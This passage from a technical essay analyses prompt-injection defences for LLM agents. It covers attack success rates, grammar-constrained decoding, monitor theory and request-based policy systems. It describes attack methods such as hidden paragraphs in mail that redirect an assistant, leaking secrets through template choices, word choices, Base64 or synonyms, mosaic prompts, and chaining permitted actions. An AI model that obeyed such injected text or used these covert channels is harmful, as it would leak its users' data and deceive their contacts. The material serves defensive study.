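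These results are more encouraging than those from 2025, when nearly every trained defence failed nearly every time, but they do not refute the earlier findings because the tests differ. Nasr and colleagues attacked published research defences with few limits on their effort, while Anthropic's attackers had 10 or 200 attempts per scenario. Earlier Anthropic system cards also included results from a public bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the company's latest model directly, but in July the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up.

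Anthropic also compared its models with those of other companies on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several developers. It consists of 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on many models. The chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and tested the other companies' models through their public services, where unknown safeguards may have been active. The set of attacks is also fixed, so a model that does well on it may still be vulnerable to new ones.

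The newest card, from September 2026, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the same benchmark. However, the injection tests included a product feature that can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8, so the result again partly reflects the surrounding system.

Within one company's range, too, more capable models are not always more robust. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 0.93% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5, a more capable model.

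The September card describes jailbreak tests of Fable 5.1 with its safeguards switched on. Gray Swan's attacker obtained useful information for 2 of 200 queries. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on cyberattack tasks, making more than 6,500 requests, and found no jailbreak that worked across tasks. It did report 11 candidate breaks, and in 10 of them the testers made only requests that Anthropic's policy permits individually. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, each with help from a weaker model. More training on refusals would not fix this, since the model was right to answer each request on its own.

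### What the percentages prove

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. After 299 attempts, the probability reaches 95%. The lowest attack success rate that Anthropic could report for its browser agent in late 2025 was 1.4%, measured for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per test environment. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% rate as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

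Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's finding that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula for independent attempts predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The risk rises more slowly because some situations are much harder to exploit than others, and further attempts on a hard one mostly fail too.

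The computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. The attacker made 2,800 attempts, and 0.54% of them, about 15, succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. A mail assistant working in a situation like the vulnerable one would almost certainly be hijacked within 200 attempts, while assistants in other situations might be much safer than the 0.54% average suggests.

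Whether failures are independent matters less when the attacker has many targets. If a message has a 1% chance of hijacking a randomly chosen assistant, an attacker who sends it to 10,000 assistants can expect about 100 successes. The expected number is the same whether every assistant fails 1% of the time or 1% of the assistants fail every time.

If n independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n, or about 1% for 300 attempts.

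For Opus 5 in the browser with auto mode, it is safer to set n to the 129 scenarios than to the 1,290 attempts, because the ten attempts in one scenario may all have failed for the same reason. No attempt succeeded, so counting scenarios gives the earlier bound of about 2.3%, while counting attempts would give 0.23%. The risk could be substantial even with the lower bound, since at a rate of 0.23% an attacker with 300 independent attempts would succeed about half the time.

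Such a bound covers only attacks from the tested distribution, and Google's results show how much that matters. The static test used 1,799 prompts, so the random error in its 18% figure is less than two percentage points. Yet TAP succeeded in 94.6% of calendar conversations once it could optimise against the new model. A static test ten times as large would have measured the 18% more precisely without revealing this weakness to adaptive attacks.

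### Does training make attacks more expensive?

Most developers who rely on training do not claim it stops every attack. Shi and colleagues argue that it makes successful attacks more difficult and resource-intensive, especially in combination with other safeguards, and may push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. OpenAI gives the same justification for its cycle of attacks and retraining. Security engineers often accept this kind of argument, because a defence that can be broken is still useful if it delays attackers long enough for someone to stop them.

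The drop from 92% to 18% on Gemini is good evidence that training stops many attacks that people copy from each other. It also suggests that many of an attacker's existing attacks will fail on a new model, so frequent retraining forces attackers to keep looking for new ones. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be detected. Training would probably stop most mass-produced injections against the mail assistant, and most owners will never face any other kind of attack.

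There is weaker evidence that a determined attacker has to spend much more. A highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to create. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its calendar attack against Gemini 2.5, the trained model, compared with 4,320 against Gemini 2.0. Each count comes from a single run, so they don't prove that the trained model was cheaper to attack, but they don't show that it was more expensive. In the email scenario, TAP used a similar number of queries against both models, but its attack on Gemini 2.5 worked about half as often.

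The coding results for Claude show a clearer increase. At the measured rates, an attacker could expect one success in about 14 attempts on Opus 4.8 and one in about 180 on Opus 5, roughly 13 times as many attempts. But 180 attempts are not many for an automated program, or even for a person. The average participant in the LLMail-Inject contest made about 550.

Detection helps only if the attempts go through a system that the defender watches. An attacker can practise on their own copy of the mail assistant, then send the owner only the invoice that worked. The developer might notice the practice runs, but the owner would not see them. The attacker can also send the same invoice to other owners, which spreads the effort of finding it over many victims.

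The protection gained by making attacks more expensive depends on what the attacker stands to gain. The added expense may be enough to protect an assistant that handles newsletters and meeting times, but it is a poor reason to let the assistant send confidential contracts without supervision, because a competitor might pay for several thousand attempts. OpenAI's advice to Atlas users reflects this limit. The company recommends using the agent without logging in to websites where possible, giving it narrow tasks, and checking carefully when it asks for confirmation before a purchase or another consequential action.

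## What does constrained decoding make impossible?

Training makes attacks on the mail assistant less likely to work, whereas the grammar mask in constrained decoding makes some outputs impossible. The format the developer chooses determines which outputs are impossible.

### From a format to a mask

The developer first defines a set of permitted strings, L. For simple formats, a regular expression is enough. This is a pattern such as "archive|reply", which permits only those two words. For tool calls, developers mostly use a JSON schema, which describes a structured record and can require, for example, that the field "to" contain one of 50 addresses. A context-free grammar is more general because its rules can refer to themselves, so it can describe brackets nested to any depth, as in program code.

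A parser then tracks how the text generated so far fits the format. Call a text s a valid prefix if some continuation would turn it into a member of L. If p(t | s) is the model's probability for token t after text s, the masked probability is

q(t | s) = p(t | s) × m(s, t) / Σ_u p(u | s) × m(s, u),

where m(s, t) is 1 if s followed by t is a valid prefix and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The model can also choose a special end token, which the mask permits only when s is already a complete member of L.

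Suppose the mail assistant has to label each message "archive" or "reply". For the first token, the model gives "Sure" 0.50, "forward" 0.20, "arch" 0.18 and "re" 0.12. Only "arch" and "re" can begin a permitted word, so the software sets the others to zero and divides by 0.30, which gives "arch" 0.6 and "re" 0.4. Suppose it draws "arch". The model now gives "ive" 0.7 and "itect" 0.3, but no permitted word begins with "architect", so "ive" gets probability 1. After that, only the end token is permitted. If a hidden paragraph had raised "forward" to 0.999, the software would still have set it to zero, but the paragraph could have changed the relative probabilities of "arch" and "re".

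Checking 100,000 tokens at every step would be slow. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) avoid this by converting the regular expression into a finite-state machine, a network of states in which each character leads from one state to the next. Before generation starts, they compute and store a list of the tokens allowed in each state. They built this method into a software library called Outlines. Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". "A" is never allowed. After ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" are allowed.

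Nested formats also need a stack that records which brackets are open. For example, the token "]}" is valid only if the list it closes is inside a record. *XGrammar* (2024) checks most tokens in advance, because their validity depends only on the current position in the grammar. It checks the rest, which also depend on the stack, during generation.

### The guarantee and its conditions

The mask supports a strong statement:

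For every prompt, every finished output belongs to L, provided that the parser is correct.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) gives a short proof. The empty text is a valid prefix, and each permitted token extends one valid prefix to another. The end token is available only when the text belongs to L, so generation can end only with a text in L. The proof doesn't depend on the weights or the prompt, so the result holds even if an attacker fully controls the model, as does the contact-list rule in the surrounding program.

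The guarantee covers only finished outputs. Most software stops the model after a set number of tokens, and a text cut off this way is only a valid prefix. This is usually harmless, because an incomplete JSON record doesn't parse. But suppose the contact list contains anna@firm.example.com and the software stops the model at anna@firm.example.co, one letter early. A program that repairs broken records by adding the missing quotation mark and bracket would send mail to an address that isn't on the list. The surrounding program should reject unfinished calls instead of repairing them.

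The parser also has to handle tokens correctly. Developers define formats in characters, but models produce tokens, and *SGLang* (2023) points out that the two do not correspond one to one. Willard and Louf give the example of a line of Python, "def foo(): pass", that a model writes as "d", "ef", " f", "oo(" and so on. The token "oo(" finishes a name and opens a bracket, so it spans two grammar symbols. An engine that permits only tokens that fit within one symbol still produces valid output, but it forces the model to use token sequences it would not normally produce. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this can lower accuracy significantly.

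### How much of a schema do engines enforce?

The program that computes the masks is called an engine, and it may not support everything in the developer's schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six engines on about 10,000 schemas from real software, generating one output per schema and checking it with a separate validator. The table shows how often the output was valid, first as a share of all schemas and then of those the engine accepted.

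| Engine | Function calls: all schemas | Function calls: accepted schemas | Hard schemas: all | Hard schemas: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 98% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 97% | 39% | 63% |
| Outlines | 95% | 96% | 3% | 6% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 93% | 28% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

(OpenAI's figures come from its own model and the others from a small Llama model, so they are not directly comparable.)

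Some failures are timeouts rather than invalid records. Outlines mostly failed this way, since the test allowed 40 seconds for preparing the schema and 40 for generation. Some engines also accept a schema but enforce only part of it, and Geng and colleagues call these engines under-constrained. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories, they found this fault in 38 categories for XGrammar, 8 for Outlines, 7 for llama.cpp and 1 for Guidance. XGrammar rarely rejected a schema, while Outlines failed to process at least one schema in 42 categories.

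For security, it is much better for an engine to reject a schema than to accept it and enforce only part of it. The developer finds out at once if the engine rejects the mail assistant's schema, but if the engine accepts it and ignores the rule about recipients, the assistant will work normally until an attacker's address gets through. OpenAI's engine accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but every output for those was valid. That result doesn't prove that the engine could never produce an invalid output. Geng and colleagues define true coverage as permitting exactly the outputs that the schema permits, and note that they can't measure it because a schema can have infinitely many valid outputs. A developer who wanted a guarantee would need a formal proof about the engine. A simpler precaution is to check each finished call with ordinary code before executing it.

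Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In the same tests, Outlines took 3.5 to 8 seconds to prepare a typical schema, then two to three times as long per token as the model alone. Guidance took about a hundredth of a second to prepare, then 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the model alone. It can skip the model whenever the schema allows only one continuation, such as the name of a required field.

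Agents make preparation harder because each request may come with a different set of tools, and an engine that stores its work for whole grammars can't reuse it. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stores work for the parts of a grammar instead. In a test of 100 requests, each with 500 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908, no complete grammar recurred, but about 96% of the smaller parts did. On a set of function-calling conversations, the new engine prepared a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for its predecessor. With models of up to 8 billion weights, the whole process was at most 6% slower than generation without a mask. These are the developers' own measurements, but they suggest that speed is no longer a good reason to leave tool calls unmasked.

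XGrammar-2 also lets the model write freely until it produces a marker that opens a tool call, such as "<function=send>", and then applies the grammar for that tool. This suits an assistant that mixes conversation with actions, but the guarantee covers only the text after a marker. The surrounding program must therefore never execute a call that the model wrote in another notation in the free text.

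Only whoever runs the model can apply a mask, because the software needs access to the probabilities at every step. In 2023, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* noted that this ruled out commercial services such as OpenAI's. OpenAI and Google have since built masks into their services, so the mail assistant's developer could use a mask without the weights, but would have to trust the provider's engine.

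### Which policies can a monitor enforce?

A perfect engine could still enforce only some kinds of rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it just before it breaks a policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A violation of a safety property shows after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can undo it. Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result as two requirements: the sequence of actions must be enough to decide whether a run complies, and a compliant run must have nothing bad happen at any point.

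A grammar mask is a monitor that acts at each token. It replaces a forbidden token with a permitted one instead of stopping the model, but Schneider considers this difference unimportant. "No send call to an address outside the list" is a safety property, because one such call breaks it.

Schneider's example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in the first, where the program may do anything, and moves to the second when the program reads a file. In the second state, it blocks every send. Dongol's fence works the same way, with untrusted mail in place of the file.

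Noninterference is not a safety property, because checking it requires comparing two runs and a monitor has access to only one. A developer can enforce a stricter rule that implies noninterference, such as a ban on sending anything after reading mail, but that rule also blocks some acceptable runs.

A monitor cannot enforce "Ben eventually gets his agenda" either. However long Ben has waited, the assistant might still send it, so the monitor can never detect a violation. A one-hour deadline makes violations detectable and turns the rule into a safety property. But a monitor that can only block actions still can't enforce the deadline, because it can't write the email for the assistant. Schneider notes that monitors cannot enforce every safety property.

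The same distinction explains why the mask's guarantee covers only finished outputs. Staying within the set of valid prefixes is a safety property, but finishing the output is not. If a text field can be any length, the mask can never force the model to close it. The developer can solve this by giving every field a maximum length, which makes L finite. The output must then finish, provided the software's token limit is high enough for the longest member of L.

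### Why masking distorts probabilities

A mask checks whether a token can lead to a permitted output, but not how likely it is to do so. This can make the model's choices much worse. Suppose the owner wants a form sent to the benefits office, whose address begins with "ben" but isn't on the contact list. The list includes Anna, who runs the office, and Ben, who has nothing to do with it. For the first token of the recipient, the model gives "ben" a probability of 0.9 and "anna" 0.1. After "ben", it would write the benefits office's address 99% of the time and Ben's 1% of the time. After "anna", it would always write Anna's.

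The mask leaves the probability of "ben" at 0.9 because "ben" can lead to a permitted address. It then removes every token that leads to the benefits office, so the rest of the address can only be Ben's, and he gets the form 90% of the time.

Suppose the developer instead lets the model write 1,000 recipients without a mask and discards the forbidden ones. Of the 900 that begin with "ben", 9 are Ben's address. All 100 that begin with "anna" are Anna's. Ben's address therefore makes up 9 of the 109 permitted recipients, or 8.3%, so the mask has made a rare mistake the most likely outcome.

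Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, show what the correct probabilities would be. Let c(s) be the probability that the model, continuing from s without a mask, ends up with a member of L. The next token should then have probability

Q(t | s) = p(t | s) × c(st) / Σ_u p(u | s) × c(su),

where st means s followed by t. In the example, c is 0.01 for "ben" and 1 for "anna". Masking uses the same formula but replaces c with 1 wherever it is above zero.

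The effect also appears in real models. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and about 90% of its outputs did. They then applied a grammar that permits only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1. Under this grammar, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced it to write 00000.

Throwing away forbidden outputs gives exactly the right probabilities, but it is slow if most outputs are forbidden. Computing c exactly is infeasible in general, because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues therefore estimate it from earlier outputs, using a method called ASAp. The first output is the same as with an ordinary mask, but the software records how much probability the mask removed. In the example, one output for Ben would be enough to record that 99% of what follows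 "ben" is forbidden, and the software would lower its estimate of c from 1 to 0.01. Over many samples, the estimates converge to the correct values. However, *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp can account for a forbidden continuation only after encountering it, so it becomes slow when there are very many. ASAp also helps little if the assistant needs only one output per request.

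*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead starts from a valid output and revises it repeatedly, so that the probabilities approach the correct ones. SHIM, the method in *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), does its extra work before generation. It trains a small model on 1,000 unmasked outputs for a grammar to predict c from the parser's current state and the candidate token. On average, SHIM reduced the distance from the correct distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of what masking leaves. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. SHIM's estimate is an average over all texts that put the parser in the same state, so it may be poor for an unusual message.

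These corrections don't affect the membership guarantee, because they only change how probability is divided among permitted tokens. They also don't make the assistant harder to attack. They restore the model's original relative probabilities for permitted outputs, which helps an attacker who has already changed those probabilities.

### Do masks make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about how much constrained decoding lowers the quality of answers. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that format restrictions, particularly masks that enforce JSON, can hurt reasoning, though they help with classification. According to Geng and colleagues, Will Kurt's reply blamed inadequate prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then ran three reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts and found no loss. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 80.1% without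 a mask and between 81.6% and 83.8% with one, depending on the engine. Their schema had a reasoning field before the answer field, which probably helped. They also published the benchmark through the Guidance project, whose engine scored best.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains much of the disagreement by separating the effect of asking for a format such as JSON in the prompt from the effect of applying a mask. Developers usually do both, and earlier tests had combined them. Across six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while the mask accounted for 1.6. Better sampling methods can therefore recover only a small part of the loss. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format recovered most of it.

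Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked to answer in a particular format. But GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59 points when a mask enforced XML, although it rose slightly with JSON. Because results can vary this much, a developer should test the exact combination of model, format and engine.

The benefit also depends on how well the constraint fits the task. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that when they match, a model with 2 billion weights gains more than one with 32 billion. For the mail assistant, the evidence supports letting the model reason in free text and masking only the tool call, because the call is short and the model has done most of its reasoning by then.

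### Constraining types as well as syntax

Grammars describe the form of a text, but many rules concern what its parts refer to. A programming language's type system, for example, records what kind of value each variable holds and rejects programs that use a value in the wrong way. In Mündler and colleagues' tests, on average only 6% of the errors that stopped generated TypeScript programs from compiling were syntax errors, and the other 94% were type errors.

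They therefore built a parser that also tracks types. In one of their examples, the variable "num" holds a number, and the model has just written "parseInt(num". Because parseInt takes text, closing the bracket here would be a type error, even though the syntax is valid. The parser searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds ".toString()", and allows the model to continue with it. It rejects a comma, because that would leave "num" as the finished argument.

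The search has to be sound, meaning that it accepts a prefix only if some continuation could turn it into a well-typed program. Otherwise the model could reach a dead end. The search may reject some correct programs, and the researchers deliberately made it stricter than TypeScript in places, for example by requiring a stated type for every function parameter.

The researchers tested six models on two sets of programming tasks. When the models wrote programs from a description, the type mask reduced the number that failed to compile by 74.8% on one set and 56.0% on the other. A perfect syntax mask would have reduced failures by only 9.0% and 4.8%. Some failures remained with the type mask, partly because the researchers stopped generation after 300 seconds and kept the unfinished program. The typical task took 39–52% longer than without a mask. The prototype also covers only part of TypeScript,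 so the guarantee doesn't extend to programs that need the rest.

Correctness improved by less than compilation errors fell. The share of newly written programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, because a program can be well typed and still compute the wrong thing. The relative gain was 37% when the task was to repair a program that didn't compile.

Types could also express some security rules. If the mail assistant's planning model writes a small program, as in CaMeL, the developer could give text from incoming mail its own type and make the send tool accept only recipients of a trusted type. A type mask would then keep the model from finishing any plan that sends mail to an address from a stranger's message. This would catch the mistake before the plan runs, whereas CaMeL's policies may stop a plan halfway through. The mask would also block the owner's request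 to answer a new customer at the address in the customer's mail, unless the developer added an operation like "endorse" in *The LLMbda Calculus*. The type system could show where a plan uses that operation, but not whether the owner would have agreed to it.

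## Which attacks survive when every output is valid?

An attacker often doesn't need a malformed output. Suppose the mail assistant's grammar requires every send call to name one of the 50 contacts and include a text. If the hidden paragraph in the invoice makes the model tell Ben that the supplier has a new bank account, the call is still valid, because Ben is on the contact list and the brackets match. Ben may then pay the attacker.

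*The Framing Gap* (2026) tests agents for leaks of this kind. In each trial, the model produces one JSON action, which either posts data to a web address or finishes the task. The trial counts as a leak if the action posts a dummy secret to an untrusted host, or if the model's reply contains the secret. A mask that enforced only the JSON format would permit all of these leaks. A stricter mask could restrict which hosts the action can name, but the secret could still appear in the reply. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), an evaluation that inspects only the model's text misses data that leaves through tool calls. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) warns that misuse of its own method could produce "syntactically valid but malicious tool calls".

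### A thousand possible emails

The developer can make the set of valid outputs much smaller by having the assistant choose from, say, 20 fixed templates instead of writing its own messages. The templates might include "Thank you, I have received your message" and "I'm afraid I can't attend the meeting". With 50 contacts, there are 1,000 possible combinations of template and recipient. At 30 seconds each, one person could review them all in a little over eight hours and remove any unsuitable ones, such as a payment confirmation addressed to someone who has nothing to do with payments. If the mask works correctly, nothing an attacker writes can make the assistant send a contract, a resignation letter like the one in OpenAI's demonstration, or any message to an outside address.

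The attacker can still make the assistant pick the wrong one of the 1,000. "I'm afraid I can't attend the meeting" is a harmless message on most days, so the reviewer allowed it for every contact. If a hidden paragraph makes the assistant send it to the company's largest customer an hour before a negotiation, the damage could be considerable. The reviewer can only establish that each message is acceptable on some occasions.

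A small set also limits how much private information a message can reveal. Suppose the hidden paragraph tells the assistant to send Ben one template if the contract is worth more than a million euros and another if it is worth less. Anyone who knows this code and can see Ben's mail learns one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice among 1,000 sends can distinguish at most 1,000 cases, so it carries at most log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits. This limit applies to an attacker who can see every contact's mail. An attacker who is one of the contacts sees one of 20 templates or nothing, which is at most log₂ 21 = 4.4 bits. (The time at which a message arrives could carry a little more.)

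Repeated sends can reveal longer secrets. A four-digit PIN contains 13.3 bits, so two sends are enough to reveal it, and 13 sends could reveal a 128-bit cryptographic key. But a monitor can cap the number of sends. With a cap of three per day, the assistant's choice of messages can reveal at most about 30 bits per day.

Even small leaks can help an attacker considerably. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) uses the same unit to analyse jailbreaks and attempts to extract a system prompt, and finds that the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the bits each response reveals. Showing the attacker the model's reasoning leaked only about half a bit more per query, but reduced the median number of queries for a jailbreak from thousands to tens.

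Suppose the developer replaces the templates with a free-text body of 200 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible bodies, so nobody can review them all. One message can carry up to 3,322 bits, enough for the parties, price and deadlines in a contract. The owner may not notice the leak even when reading the message before it is sent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that an injection could hide sensitive data in a reply using non-printing characters. A mask can ban those characters, but it cannot easily ban a code based on ordinary words. If a message has 30 places where either of two wordings would sound natural, those choices can carry 30 bits.

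Free text is dangerous even if every recipient is a trusted colleague. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an injected email that asks a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. No secret leaves the company, and the coworker has good reason to trust the sender.

### Allowed lists and forbidden lists

Nobody can list every acceptable free-text message, so a developer might list the unacceptable ones instead. A mask can enforce that list just as strictly. If it includes the word "contract", for example, the mask can ensure that no output contains that string.

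An attacker can get around a mask that blocks the string "contract", because the model can still write "agreement", "contrato" in Portuguese, or "Y29udHJhY3Q=", which is "contract" in Base64. As with filters on incoming mail, no list can cover every variant. The mask may even help the attacker find a paraphrase, because a synonym is often the most probable token left after the mask removes "contract".

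*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that this weakness affects any filter that judges a text by its meaning. If the recipient can reverse a transformation, the transformed text reveals as much as the original. In one example, a user tells a model with a code interpreter to shift every letter of its answer by three places. The sender and recipient could also have agreed on a private code in which "See you on Tuesday" means that the company's bid is below a million. No filter can discover this from the sentence alone. Models make mistakes with complicated transformations, so not every such attack works in practice, but a code interpreter removes much of this difficulty.

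Attackers can also split forbidden content into permitted pieces, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Someone who knows how a malicious program is built can request its parts in separate conversations, where each part looks harmless. An injection could also make the mail assistant reveal a contract one harmless sentence at a time.

An oversight usually does less damage on an allowed list than on a forbidden list, where an attacker can use any harmful phrase the developer forgot. If the developer leaves a harmless message off an allowed list, the assistant can't send it, and the owner will probably complain. Glukhov and colleagues accept that restricting a model to pre-approved outputs prevents unexpected ones, but note that it makes the model less useful.

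An attack can also get past an allowed list by combining permitted actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that may use only two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injection could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, so reviewing each action separately is not always enough. The mail assistant's 1,000 permitted sends form a million ordered pairs, too many to review by hand, so the developer needs general rules about sequences.

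### Rules that depend on the request

A fixed list has to include everything any request might need. But if the owner asks the assistant to answer Ben, the other 49 contacts are unnecessary, and removing them leaves only 20 possible sends.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDA, a system that restricts outputs in this way. It uses diffusion language models, which start with noise or blanks in many positions and revise the text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. At each step, CoDA finds fields such as the tool name and recipient in the current draft and suppresses tokens that don't fit a permitted value. It checks complete values because checking tokens separately could let through a mixture of permitted values. For example, if "Alice" consists of the tokens "Al" and "ice", and "Bob" of "B" and "ob", permitting all four tokens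 separately would also allow "Alob".

The policy depends on the user's request and the available tools, and it doesn't change after the agent reads untrusted text. For a request to refund a particular bank account, Claude Opus 5 wrote a policy that allowed only two of the 11 banking tools, the ones for looking up recent transactions and sending money. CoDA then restricted the recipient to the account in the request. The request didn't state an amount, so the agent still had to take it from the transaction records.

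Cardei and colleagues tested CoDA on the AgentDojo tasks with two diffusion models and an attacker who could refine each injection over 100 attempts. No attack succeeded when people had checked and revised the policies. When language models wrote the policies without human help, attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and in none of the others. The human-checked policies lowered task completion for banking but raised it for travel. The banking result suggests that people should check automatic policies where money is involved, although developers will be tempted to use them unchecked because each one costs only 0.8 to 4 cents and takes five to nine seconds to produce. The results for the human-checked policies are optimistic, because the researchers refined those policies using test runs during development.

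Even under a good policy, an attacker can steer the agent among the allowed actions, as Cardei and colleagues acknowledge. In one test, the user asked the agent to read a letter from a landlord and update an address. The letter also contained an instruction to redirect a recurring payment. The undefended agent did both, while CoDA changed only the address. But if the attacker had put a false address in the letter, CoDA's banking rules would not have blocked it, since they do not restrict values that have to come from a file. The mail assistant would have the same problem with the request "Answer the routine requests in today's mail", which doesn't name a recipient.

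### Rules about the order of actions

Many company rules govern the order of actions. For example, a customer service agent must confirm a customer's identity before opening an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules while the model writes a tool call. Agent-C passes the rules, the proposed call and a record of all previous calls and their results to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If they can't, Agent-C makes the model rewrite all or part of the call. With commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities, it requests a whole new call.

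Kamath and colleagues prove that any call Agent-C returns keeps the sequence within the written rules, as long as no other program changes the data in the meantime. They tested Agent-C on simulated retail and airline customer service. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed in compliance with the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, conformance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and compliant task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. In 34 further tasks, the user tried to make the agent break a rule, and Agent-C prevented all the harmful actions. Strict rules don't necessarily make an agent less useful, because a model whose call fails the check can often find a permitted way to finish the task.

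*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adds advice on how to finish the task. In one example, a travel manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. Without help, agents sometimes invented an urgent reason or never booked anything. MENTOR can return text that gives the reason a call was blocked and suggests a permitted one. It can also mask tokens that lead to forbidden calls and raise the probability of tokens that lead towards finishing the task.

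The benchmarks test compliance with manuals rather than resistance to injection. Their measure is demanding because a task counts only if all five runs succeed. With text advice, the share of tasks that met this standard rose from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini on airline tasks, but only from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks. In a banking test, text advice worked better than masking for all four open-weight models. Masking doesn't guarantee compliance here, because MENTOR restricts each argument separately and two values that are each permitted may be forbidden together. MENTOR therefore checks the finished call again.

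MENTOR also uses a language model to convert the task description and free-text tool outputs into facts for its rules. An attacker who can write one of those outputs could try to make that model produce false facts. If the attack succeeded, MENTOR would apply its rules correctly to those false facts.

### Robots and code

Checking each of a robot's actions separately can leave it stuck. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) study models that turn camera images and a spoken or written task into movements. A safe movement can lead to a position from which the robot's policy can no longer finish safely. Their decoder therefore takes into account what each candidate movement makes possible later. In one simulated search for an apple, the original policy failed with a safety cost of 23. A decoder that checked only the next movements ended early with a cost of 3,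 and the new decoder reached the apple with a cost of 11.

Across six settings, the method lowered the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. This improvement is useful, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because a robot's next state depends on the world as well as on its output, and the decoder has to estimate the consequences. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) addresses rules with explicit time limits, which a check on one movement cannot cover either.

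A similar problem arises for programs, because a checker may not be able to tell from half a program whether the whole will be secure. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) gives the example of code that has not yet cleaned up a user's input but may do so later. Rejecting that code immediately would also rule out many secure programs. The paper argues that models which draft all parts of a program together are better suited to security rules, since a checker can examine the complete draft.

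*AGDecode* (2026) checks whether a partial program can still be completed safely. It uses solvers to enforce safety properties along paths through a C program, and its guarantee is relative to an ideal verification program. Some tokens take much longer to check than others, which the paper describes as an open problem.

*PackMonitor* (2026) aims to keep models from inventing the names of software packages. An allowed list suits this task because a package either exists or it doesn't. However, malicious packages also exist, so the list would have to exclude them on other grounds.

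### Who writes the grammar?

Someone who knows both the task and the tools has to decide what each grammar or policy permits. For the mail assistant's templates, this would be the developer together with the owner or the owner's employer. The grammar must not depend on text from incoming mail, because a stranger could then add an address to the list.

Even a careful author can leave out an option the model needs. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a mask which permits only ten tool names tends to remove the option of using no tool. The mail assistant's list of 1,000 sends has the same flaw. If the mask requires one of them, the assistant has to write to somebody even when the only new message is an advertisement, so the author must add "send nothing" as option 1,001.

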